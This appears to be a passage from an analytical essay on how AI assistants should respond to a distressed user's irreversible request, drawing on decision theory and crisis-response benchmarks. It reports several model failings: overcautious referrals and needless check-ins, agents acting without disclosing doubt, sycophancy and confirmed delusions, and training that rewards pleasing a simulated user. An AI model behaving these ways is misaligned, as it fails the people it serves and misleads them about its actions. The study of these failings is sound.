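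Earlier tests of conflicting instructions found the opposite, that models seldom asked about a conflict. The difference may come from the prompts, since Li and colleagues listed asking as a possible answer and an ordinary request doesn't. Their puzzles also had exact solutions, only one source of doubt at a time and no upset users, so we can't use the 14% to estimate how often an assistant would question the tenant needlessly.

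On half of the puzzles, Li and colleagues also told the models what an answer had to contain, which raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 92.59% to 94.58%. When the model also had to give its evidence, such as the best action under each possible ordering, accuracy reached 97.59%. Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved too. Before questioning the tenant, an assistant could likewise write out privately what it would do if the flat mattered most and what it would do if telling him off did. If the two plans are the same, it can drop the question.

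### What a wrong guess would cost

The rule treats every possible ordering alike, no matter how unlikely it is or how little a mistake would matter. If the assistant followed it strictly, it would keep asking about the email even when it was 99% sure of the answer. Expected loss accounts for both factors by multiplying the severity of each mistake by its probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that sending the email does the tenant 100 units of expected harm if the flat matters most to her, and that holding it until morning does her 10 units if telling him off matters most. The 100 already allows for the chance that the email does no harm.

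| Action | Flat comes first (0.80) | Telling him off comes first (0.20) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send tonight | 100 | 0 | 0.80 × 100 = 80 |
| Hold until morning | 0 | 10 | 0.20 × 10 = 2 |

Holding is far better. If p is the probability that the flat comes first, sending has the lower expected loss only when 100p < 10(1 − p), that is, when p is below 1/11 (about 0.09).

With all three of her statements weighted equally, the probability was only 0.25. Even then, sending the email would have an expected loss of 25, compared with 7.5 for holding it. Equal weighting reversed the conclusion about her priorities, but the assistant should still hold the email.

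The losses now matter more than the probability, and the assistant has guessed those too. At 0.80, holding the message is still better unless waiting would harm her more than four times as much as sending. Only a very unusual insult would meet that condition, but another kind of message easily could. If she had asked the assistant to send an objection to her eviction and the deadline was midnight, she could lose the flat if the assistant held it. The 10 may also be too low, since a developer choosing these numbers calmly could underrate how much it hurts her to lie awake with the thing unsaid.

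### What another question is worth

Holding the email has an expected loss of 2. A perfectly reliable answer from the tenant about which want matters most to her would let the assistant avoid that loss completely, so no question about her priorities can be worth more than 2 tonight.

A real answer, which might be wrong, would be worth less. To bring the probability below 1/11, her answer would have to move the odds on the flat from 4 to 1 to below 1 to 10. That is a factor of more than 40, which requires an answer more than 97.5% reliable. An answer that is right 90% of the time moves the odds only by a factor of 9, so if the assistant went purely by expected loss, it would hold the email whatever she said, and asking would not change its decision.

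In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models work out what each question was worth in this way and ask it only if that outweighed the burden on the user. The models guessed animals, diagnosed illnesses, recommended flights and shopped online. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, so it justified more questions. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, a model using this alternative would question the tenant again, because 0.80 is too low, even though neither answer would change the decision.

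*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds another option, acting and letting the user correct the result. In one test, an assistant cooked for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The paper's method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could correct a wrong answer, since it often learned as much from a correction as it would have from a question.

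The tenant can correct a draft in the same way. If the assistant wrongly guesses that she wants to mention the deposit, she can delete the line, which is less trouble than answering a question about it. She can't correct the email once the landlord has read it, so any question the assistant asks should be about sending it.

Asking questions is also riskier when someone is upset. Suppose another question might make the tenant close the window and send the email herself, with the same expected loss of 80. A 2.5% chance of this would cancel out the value of even a perfect answer, because 0.025 × 80 = 2. Holding the email without asking again could also drive her away, and what she writes alone may be worse. If her version would cause a loss of 150 and the assistant's a loss of 100, sending the assistant's version becomes the better choice once there is about a 66% chance that she would otherwise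 send hers. Anthropic considers it a fault for Claude to check in more than necessary, and warns it never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

The arithmetic leaves out another reason to ask, which is that the answer can change what the assistant has permission to do. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts this among the changes that make a question worth asking. If the tenant says she knows a court might see the email and wants it sent anyway, she may not change the assistant's estimate of her priorities by much, but she has made a decision about her own affairs, and that could be enough to give the assistant permission to send it.

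### Steps the tenant can take back

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for acting on a request that depends on a doubtful claim. The agent may act if it has seen that the claim is true, if the user has settled it when asked, or if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. Sending the tenant's email depends on the claim that she would accept the risk to the flat. The assistant hasn't seen that this is true and she hasn't answered, so it needs a step she can reverse.

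Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action: there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A saved draft meets all three. A delivered email fails the last, and they put it in the most serious of their five classes even if the sender can delete the message. A follow-up can still limit the damage. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls an action compensatable if a later one can counterbalance it, as when someone sends a cancellation after a mistaken notice. If the tenant apologised on Thursday, the landlord might soften, but he would still have the first email to show a court.

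The assistant could also schedule the email for eight in the morning, if the mail program allows it, and tell her how to cancel. That follows her instruction more closely than a draft does, but the email goes out if she oversleeps or forgets to cancel it, whereas a draft stays unsent. Since a mistaken send is the worse error here, the draft is the better default.

A reversible step protects the tenant only if she knows about it. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a tool for undoing an action, and those that had been holding back became more willing to act. But of the 12 that acted despite a sign of doubt, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. These were older models, and the newest ones in the study were much more careful in its other tests. An assistant can also fail to tell the user that it held back. If it saves the tenant's draft and says only "Done", she will go to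 bed believing that the landlord has her message.

So the assistant should say what it has done and what it has assumed:

> It's in your drafts. I haven't sent it, because he could show it to a court and I'm assuming you don't want to risk the flat tonight. If I've got that wrong, I'll send it if you reply "send it anyway."

She doesn't have to answer, and if she does, she can see the risk. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes a similar design for quarrelling couples. It stops an aggressive message before it reaches the partner and offers guidance on rewording it, but a skip button lets the sender send the original unchanged. Its account of earlier work suggests that interrupting people isn't enough, because they also need to know what to do next. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites work on deliberate pauses in which too little friction left people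 skimming and too much burdened them needlessly.

If the assistant paused like this before everything it did, the tenant would stop reading. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions can teach them to approve every request automatically. Irreversible actions are rare enough that the assistant can treat them differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by AI agents, of which Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share may be higher for an assistant that mostly handles someone's mail.

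Suppose the tenant writes "send it anyway". If we treat this as a calm statement with a reliability of 0.9, the probability that the flat comes first falls to 0.31. The expected losses are then 31 for sending and 7 for holding, so holding is still better by about 24. But the loss of 10 assigned to waiting covered only the frustration of waiting, and left out the harm of overruling an adult who knows the risk and is writing to her own landlord. Anyone who puts that harm above 24 on this scale should want the email sent. The earlier argument about paternalism supports that view, so the assistant should send it.

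If she doesn't reply, the assistant should raise the draft when she next writes. Her answer will be more useful then, because she may have slept and the facts may have changed. By Thursday, for example, she may have spoken to a housing adviser. The assistant could then ask whether she wants to send the draft, change it or throw it away.

### When the assistant should refuse

Some requests call for more than a pause, even if they express what the person wants most at that moment. Danger to life is the clearest case. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The assistant should say it is worried about the user's safety and point them to a crisis line rather than name a shop, even though the user hasn't mentioned suicide.

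A fairly small suspicion is enough to withhold an answer when the expected loss from giving it is greater. If wrongly withholding the answer does 10 units of harm and wrongly giving it does 10,000, the assistant should answer only if the probability of danger is below about 1 in 1,000. The tenant said earlier that she wasn't thinking about killing herself, but if she then asked about rope, the assistant could no longer rely on that alone. She might only be packing for the move, so the assistant should ask her directly again and explain why.

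Refusing doesn't give the assistant permission to take over. In another of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user reports a stranger outside their home. The assistant should tell them to call the emergency services, and it oversteps if it says it is contacting the police itself.

Irreversible harm is harder to define. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm", even if asked. Read literally, that might rule out sending the angry email, since she can't take it back. But Anthropic also tells Claude to weigh how likely and how serious a harm is, whether the person has consented and how vulnerable they are, and to respect people's right to take risks with their own lives. By those standards, whether to send the email is her decision.

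Suppose the tenant had instead written, "Tell him he's won, we'll be out by Friday." Sending that could give up rights she doesn't know she has, and her daughter would lose her home too. The landlord would lose nothing by hearing it a day later. The assistant should write the draft if she wants it, but wait to send it until she has had advice or at least some sleep. If she orders it to delete her correspondence with him, it should hold off on that too, since she may need the messages as evidence. OpenAI's example of an email clean-up suggests an easy substitute, archiving them.

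If the tenant asks for help to hurt someone, her priorities no longer decide what the assistant should do. She might want to threaten the landlord's son more than she wants the flat, even when calm and fully informed, but the assistant should refuse because of what the threat would do to him. Anthropic rules out helping anyone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others, and making defamatory claims about real people. The assistant can still help her write an angry email to the landlord. If he lied about needing the flat, it can help her say so as bluntly as she likes. If she wants to include a threat or an invented crime, the assistant should leave that out, tell her it has done so, and keep working on the rest.

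## How current models respond to people in distress

Researchers have tested how models reply to people in distress, though mostly in conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health crises. The results are therefore much better evidence of how an assistant would handle the tenant's sentence about the night than of how it would handle her email. Nearly all the people in these tests are invented, and developers have since released newer versions of many of the models.

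### How DistressBench scores a reply

DistressBench, from researchers at the data and testing company Scale AI, tests 25 models. Its 718 conversations span 23 kinds of crisis, including suicide planning, grief and uncontrolled anger. The user writes one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. The user's messages are fixed in advance, and the model writes every reply.

For most conversations, a language model drafted the rubric from a clinician's notes and the clinician then revised it. Clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. A rubric has between 6 and 20 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. Three language models vote on whether the reply meets each criterion, and a partly met criterion counts as missed. The score is then

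score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Here is an invented rubric for the tenant's first message. The "draft and question" reply is the one recommended earlier, which offers to start on the email and asks whether she is thinking about killing herself. The "crisis only" reply does everything on the list but never mentions the email.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft and question | Crisis only |
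|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicide | 20 | Met | Met |
| Recognises that she may be in danger tonight | 18 | Met | Met |
| Names a crisis line | 16 | Missed | Met |
| Suggests a way to feel calmer | 12 | Missed | Met |
| Shows sympathy about the eviction | 10 | Met | Met |
| Says that it can't replace professional care | 4 | Missed | Met |
| **Score** | **80** | **48/80 = 60%** | **80/80 = 100%** |

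A clinician could have added a criterion about the email, and the "crisis only" reply would then have lost marks. Without such a criterion in the rubric, the score can't reflect what she asked for.

In longer conversations, Rein and colleagues grade only the last reply, because it is the one the user is left with. An assistant could therefore give the tenant a crisis line in its first message, help with the email in its third as she asked, and lose marks for not repeating the number. When the researchers also gave credit for anything the model had said earlier, about 13% more of the criteria counted as met.

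### What the models did well and badly

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4% and the lowest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. Replies that clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubric. Their score shows that one reply can meet nearly all the criteria, but it is weak evidence of how a clinician would do in a live chat. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in the rubric in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

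| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Not suggesting anything harmful | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to suitable crisis services | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation: practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that it is no substitute for a professional | 8.3% | 84.6% |

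The models were good at avoiding harm but much weaker at helping. The low figure for disclaimers matters least, because the drafting model had to propose a disclaimer for every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. The low figure for de-escalation is harder to excuse. A model could be kind to the tenant and say nothing harmful, yet fail to suggest anything she could do in the next hour.

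Muse Spark may lead partly because its replies are long. Its median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. After a statistical adjustment for length, it fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space. But someone as upset as the tenant might not read 747 words, and the score doesn't reflect that.

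It is also unclear how closely the score follows a clinician's overall opinion. Clinicians judged whether they would send each of 492 replies. The replies they would have sent met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for the rest. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send. They agreed much better on individual criteria, and the three judging models matched them well on these. The scores are therefore a fair measure of how many criteria a reply met, but much weaker evidence that the reply was good.

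#### Silence

Claude Fable 5 gave an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked it. The rate was 34.2% for conversations in which the user's agitation escalated and 15.3% for those about uncontrolled anger, but only 0.8% for those about planning a suicide.

Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people using the ordinary Claude app may never encounter it. The rate fell to 1.7% with Claude Fable 5.1, which explains why the newer version scored higher overall (71.6% against 69.4%). It did slightly worse in the conversations that both versions answered.

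### Noticing danger without acting on it

Most of the models' failures came after they had recognised that something was wrong. Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of all conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action the clinician had specified for getting help. The best-scoring model missed at least one such action in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

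In most of the misses that make up the 35.3%, the model gave incomplete help. In a sample of 200 conversations with these misses, 94.5% contained some encouragement to contact a crisis line, a professional or someone the user trusted, and only 8% contained nothing adequate to the risk. More often the advice was too general, or the model had given it earlier and left it out of the last reply.

The researchers also showed models one of their own failed replies next to one that met the criterion, without saying which was which, and asked which was the better message. The models preferred their own most of the time. After reading the criterion, they could usually identify the reply that met it, so they understood the requirement but didn't think meeting it made the message better. In 39.4% of their explanations about crisis services, they argued that leaving the item out had been right. Style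 explains some of this, because the models were more likely to prefer a complete reply when another model had written it. Some of the omissions may also have been good judgement, but the experiment can't determine whether they were.

#### Asking about suicide

A second test, *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), uses longer conversations. A language model plays 100 invented users whose risk of suicide ranges from none to high, and each user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. Another model then answers up to 35 short questions about whether the chatbot detected the risk, confirmed it by asking, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. The worst failure in each of these five areas determines the rating for that area.

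In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an earlier version of the test against human judgement. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three clinicians rating each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judging model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians and most of the authors work for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so an outside check would be useful.

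The clinicians judged that the chatbot had failed to respond to signs of risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53.3% they judged that it had failed to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. The second failure matters most for the tenant's first message. A reply offering sympathy and a phone number would respond to the words "get through the night" but leave it unclear what she meant by them.

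Rein and colleagues cite a later VERA-MH test of ten general-purpose models. The models did best at detection, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. That looks much worse than DistressBench's median of 70.3% for crisis services, though scoring may explain some of the gap. DistressBench scores include credit for each thing a model does, while VERA-MH scores are based on the worst thing that went wrong in a conversation.

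#### Going along with the user's story

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, studied what can stop a model from acting on distress it has detected. They simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns between six models and 30 invented people, whose distress grew until they mentioned harming themselves or others. Each person appeared in two matched versions, one with distress alone and one with a delusion as well, such as the belief that they had received a spiritual revelation.

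When told to assess the user's distress before replying, the models recognised it almost equally well whether or not the user was also deluded. But without that instruction, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed the user towards help far less often when delusion was present. In the most dangerous part of the conversation, it did so in 37.2% of its replies to the user who was only distressed and 8.3% of its replies to the user who was also deluded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, while the other four models did so in 41% to 61%.

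Models that validated the user's feelings for several turns in a row intervened less in both versions, so sympathy alone didn't explain the difference. The conversations involving delusion differed in that the models accepted the user's account of the facts. The longer a model had accepted the delusion, the less likely it was to intervene.

The tenant isn't deluded, so this evidence applies to her only by analogy. An assistant can agree that an eviction is frightening without agreeing that the landlord is out to ruin her. After agreeing with the second claim for twenty messages, it may have trouble questioning the email. An assistant can also be too quick to doubt. Models confirmed fewer delusions when asked to check for them before planning a reply, but the check was unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed. A model like that might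 well doubt a tenant who said her landlord had been letting himself into the flat.

### When the danger is less obvious

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) audited five models using 2,046 inputs drawn at random from 12 public collections of mental health messages, some written by people and some by machines. Each model answered each input three times, with no other context. GPT-4o mini then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness had helped write.

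Harmful replies were rare overall, ranging from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. But 60.2% of the inputs involved no crisis, which lowers these averages. Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about self-harm were harmful 17.5% of the time, while GPT-5 nano's rate was at most 1.2% in every category. The worst replies often began with a warning, then gave the dangerous information anyway. Models had the most trouble when someone asked a factual question without saying why.

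GPT-4o mini was both the judge and one of the five models tested. Its own responses got the lowest average score, so it probably had little bias towards them, but its ratings matched the human raters' less closely than theirs matched each other. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 nano did better than GPT-4o mini, which suggests that the older figures overstate the danger today.

The human experts also had difficulty classifying messages. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled the same message no crisis about half the time. If trained people disagree that often about a few lines of text, an assistant shouldn't expect to settle what the tenant means by reading her sentence more carefully, and has to ask her.

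In longer role plays, most models handled explicit suicide risk well but again did worse with subtle signs. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the company mpathic tested six models on 300 conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The models' advice tended to get worse in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked highest for safety and helpfulness combined, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. Results were worse in a separate test on eating disorders.

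Axios gives no scores, so we can't tell how large these differences were. Leading AI companies also pay mpathic to advise them. Danielle Schlosser, mpathic's co-founder, blamed part of the problem on models' tendency to agree with the user, for example when someone asks for help planning a diet of 500 calories a day, a request that is clear but dangerous to grant.

Rein and colleagues looked at much longer conversations in a small side study. People trained to provoke failures held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and 18 of them ended with at least one serious fault. The most common fault, in 15 conversations, was sycophancy, where the model kept validating the user when it should have stepped in. Because these people were trying to make the model fail, we can't infer from this result how often an ordinary long conversation goes wrong.

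### What changes when the evaluator knows the person

These scores don't account for a user's circumstances, such as having a child at school nearby and no savings, unless the user mentions them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how much such facts matter. They put common questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without a profile of the person asking and then with one. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which described users of low, medium and high vulnerability.

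The answers averaged about 5 (safe) when rated without a user profile, but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when rated for highly vulnerable users. For example, if someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, advice to eat a little less and exercise more suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

Scores for users of low vulnerability rose slightly when the evaluator saw their profiles, so it wasn't simply marking down every answer that came with one. But nobody systematically checked its ratings against human ones, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. The questions also concerned everyday advice, not crises. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added personal details to the questions themselves, either ones users said they would disclose or ones professionals considered relevant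 to safety. Neither set closed the gap completely.

In the tenant's case, an evaluator who read only tonight's conversation could give full marks to a well-written, furious email, but might reconsider after learning that she can't move because of her daughter's school. If she had already signed a lease elsewhere, the email would be much less risky, and a reply that fussed over it would be worse. Tests that start every conversation with no history can't show whether a model would connect the email with a remark from weeks ago.

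### Whose priorities the scores reflect

An evaluator who knows that the tenant has a daughter and little money can tell what she stands to lose, but not whether she would accept the risk. Finding that out would require a test that records how the user ranks their own wants, and none of these tests does.

| Test | What it records about the user | What decides which parts of a reply matter |
|---|---|---|
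| Rein and colleagues | Type and stage of crisis, age group | Weights set by a clinician for that conversation |
| Belli and colleagues | Suicide risk, openness, isolation, recent triggers | The developers' view of which failures are most harmful |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez | One message and a crisis category | Expert criteria for that category |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Vulnerabilities, symptoms and any delusion | Fixed scales for safety and empathy |
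| Kempermann and colleagues | Personal circumstances | How likely and how severe the harm would be |

Axios's account of mpathic's role plays doesn't mention ranking the person's wants. CompanionBench specifies what each scripted user wants most, and AWARE-US specifies a full ranking of wants, but only for choosing a car. Neither test involves a user in crisis.

DistressBench's weights look the most like a priority ordering because they show what a clinician thinks matters most in a particular conversation. A clinician who gives 20 points to asking about suicide and 10 to sympathy is judging what the person needs. The person might agree once calm and informed, and the weights would then approximate the ordering that earlier seemed the most defensible target. But the person is fictional, so nobody could ask them, and the clinician's notes need not cover which wants the person would give up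 for others.

The total score is an imprecise record even of the clinician's priorities, because adding points together lets smaller items make up for a large one. On the invented rubric for the tenant, a reply that met every criterion except the most important one, asking about suicide, would get 60 points out of 80, or 75%. It would beat the reply that asked about suicide and offered to start on the email, which got 60%.

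The weights seem to have little effect on which models rank highest. When Rein and colleagues gave every criterion the same weight, no model moved more than two places in the table. This is reassuring for comparing models, since the ranking doesn't depend on the exact weights chosen. It also means that a high rank is poor evidence that a model gets the most important thing right first, because models that meet many of the criteria rank high under either method.

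VERA-MH instead bases each rating on the worst failure. Warmth cannot offset a failure to ask about suicide, because the two are rated in separate areas and the results are not combined. This works better in a crisis, when some omissions are worse than any number of missed courtesies. But the developers still decide how serious each failure is, and a user who cared most about finishing a letter to her landlord could not change their ranking.

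The simulated users in VERA-MH can show that a reply has missed what they wanted in one way, by leaving the conversation. Belli and colleagues told the model playing the user to leave if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more of value to offer, and many conversations ended in what looked like frustration. The chatbot may have kept repeating itself, or it may never have addressed the user's problem. Without a record of what each user wanted most, nobody can tell which. Clinicians in the validation study also rated the users' writing as only somewhat realistic, and how openly the users spoke about suicide matched the instructions in just 36.5% of ratings.

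### When a referral displaces what the person wants

This matters most for referrals, because models make them so readily and score better on the tests when they do. If the tenant is thinking about killing herself, a crisis line serves her, because she has to stay alive to keep the flat, recover the deposit or tell the landlord off. She said she didn't know how she would get through the night, and someone on the line can help with that.

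If she only means that she won't sleep, the same phone number may do no harm as one line in a longer reply. It gets in the way of what she wants when it replaces the email or signals that the conversation is over. Arnaiz-Rodriguez found that GPT-4o mini often answered crisis messages by apologizing, saying it couldn't provide the help the person needed, and suggesting a professional. Middling replies like these made up 26.9% of its answers to messages about suicidal thoughts. They are safe in a narrow sense, but someone who has just worked up the courage to write might feel turned away.

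In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with the open model OLMo-2-32b. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a recent setback such as losing a job. The participants worded the disclosures themselves and recorded what each of the model's 829 replies contained.

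Nearly every reply expressed empathy and urged the client to seek support, but only 41% named a specific service and 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the client revealed more, and by the seventh message the model was 16% as likely to offer one as at the start. It acknowledged the risk more often as the conversation went on, so it seemed to get better at recognizing the danger even as it invited less discussion.

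This pattern is especially bad for a person who most wants to be heard, because each further disclosure makes the reply less welcoming. The study can't show that including a referral made the model less likely to invite the person to say more, since almost all the replies contained a referral, with or without an invitation. It tested one open model from 2025, and the therapists assessed the replies, so it doesn't show how a suicidal person would have felt reading them. Judd and colleagues think such a person might feel dismissed and be slower to seek help again.

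A referral can also conflict with something the person is trying to avoid, as when an assistant suggests that someone afraid of being a burden call a friend. VERA-MH partly accounts for this by marking a chatbot down if it ignores whatever might stop the user from getting help. In the validation study, 11.5% of ratings on guiding users to human care recorded a potentially harmful failure to do so. Asking "Is there anything that would make it hard to call them tonight?" is good crisis practice, and the answer may reveal a want the person hasn't stated.

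Clinicians find it hard to judge when to guide a user to human care. Bentley and colleagues examined five areas, and this one stood out for disagreement, with raters differing 34% of the time. If professionals don't agree on when to refer someone, a model can't simply copy their view.

The tests also cover a narrow range of referrals. DistressBench's referral criteria mostly concern crisis services, and VERA-MH checks for referrals to crisis lines, professional care and trusted people. The tenant might benefit more from a housing adviser, who could help with both the flat and the deposit, and whose advice might also make the following night easier. A reply that referred her to one would probably get no credit for doing so unless a clinician had included it in the rubric.

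Once the tenant has said that she isn't suicidal, the two tests may even reward opposite behavior. DistressBench counts only the last reply, so an assistant can protect its score by repeating the crisis line at the end of every message. VERA-MH gives a lower rating to an assistant that repeats safety questions without any new sign of danger. The tenant would probably prefer VERA-MH's approach, because she has answered the question and is still waiting for her email.

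## Training the model to do this and testing whether it can

Training makes a model better at whatever its developer scores, and none of the tests of crisis replies scores how well a reply serves what the person wants most. A developer who wants an assistant to handle the tenant well has to supply that score, or written principles or example replies that teach the same behavior.

### Principles and examples

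The easiest method is to write down what the model should do. In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies to fit written principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. A principle for the tenant might read, "If someone who is upset asks for a step they can't take back, tell them what they could lose, ask once whether they want to go ahead, and follow their answer."

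A developer can revise that sentence in a minute, but it doesn't specify which of her wants the email puts at risk. A model that grades its own work may also miss what it left out, as Rein and colleagues found, so a general principle probably needs specific criteria too.

Clinicians can also write replies for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). The choice of examples matters as much as their quality. If everyone in them is glad they waited, the model will learn to stall. For each tenant who answers that the flat matters more, the examples need another who says she knows the risk, repeats her instruction and gets her email sent. Clinicians have time to write only so many of these pairs, and a model can copy the sympathetic opening and the careful question without learning when either is needed.

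### Practice with simulated users

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many replies, receives a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce replies like those that scored well. Developers can't try these replies on thousands of frightened people, so they use simulated users.

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated users built for emotional support conversations. Each has a personality, a situation, a stated goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting only to vent or wanting help with a moral dilemma. After every reply, the language model playing the user estimates how the reply would make that person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and then answers in character.

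The final score correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use to judge helping relationships. But DeepSeek-V3, the model that played the users by default, also filled in the questionnaire, based on the users' simulated thoughts. The correlation therefore shows that the model was fairly consistent with itself, but not that real people would have felt the same way.

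Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned this test into a training method. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, held conversations of up to ten turns with the simulated users, and its reward was

reward = final emotion score / 100

The model's average score on the original test rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model at the time. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%, and the model lost little of its ability in mathematics. Its style moved from well below zero to about +4 on a scale from −5 (offering solutions) to +5 (offering empathy). It praised users increasingly often and seldom gave advice.

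Wang, Ma and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but the model may equally have learned to do whatever DeepSeek-V3 responds well to, since DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. With simulated users who were more reserved and harder to satisfy, the trained model's score dropped to 59.6.

The reward could also favor the wrong response to the tenant. Suppose a simulated tenant ends with a mood score of 90 if the assistant takes her side and sends the email, and 65 if it asks about the flat. The rewards are 0.90 and 0.65, and the conversation ends before the landlord reads the email. A careful script could reverse the ranking, for example by making her mood collapse when she remembers the school. But then the training would depend on someone having written that reaction, and mood would still be an indirect measure of whether she got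 what she most wanted.

A more direct reward would use the ordering itself:

reward = value of the result under her true ordering − cost per question × number of questions

*UserBench* (Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It simulates travellers who describe their plans vaguely and reveal their preferences bit by bit, often indirectly. On average, models gave answers that fitted all of a traveller's preferences only about 20% of the time, and even the best models of that year uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. *UserRL*, a follow-up by the same group, trained models on similar tasks. The models needed to imitate good conversations before reinforcement learning could improve them much. But the travellers were calm and the preferences they revealed were real, so a model trained only on them could learn to believe everything the tenant types.

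Training with more difficult simulated users can make a model worse. Wang, Ma and colleagues also trained models with the reserved users from the start, and these models did worse even when tested on reserved users (44.7, against 59.6 for the model trained with the easier ones). This is probably because a model that almost never gets a good reaction early in training has little to learn from. Training might therefore start with users who answer plainly and introduce the contradictory ones later, but the study didn't test that order.

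### Rewarding approval

Developers can also train a model on feedback from real users, who click a thumbs-up or choose the better of two replies. At one in the morning, the tenant would probably give a thumbs-up to an assistant that sent the email for her. That feedback would record what pleases her while she is distressed, so training on it would teach the model at best to follow how she ranks her wants that night, and at worst to follow her latest instruction.

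Experiments on quarrels between people suggest that this is a real problem. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises work by Cheng and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. People preferred replies that validated them, but these replies also changed how they judged their own responsibility and whether they intended to repair the relationship. The original paper reports that they became more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. A tenant in dispute with her landlord is in a similar position, and her landlord can also evict her.

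A developer could ask for the rating on Thursday instead, though her answer might then depend partly on how the landlord had reacted. Asking before the landlord replies, if possible, and asking whether the assistant did the right thing given what it knew that night could reduce this effect. Fewer people would answer a later request, and those who had closed the window in anger would be the least likely to.

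### What training for warmth does to accuracy

A developer might try to avoid these problems by training the assistant to be kind without changing its judgement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this is possible. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and asked them factual questions, including medical ones.

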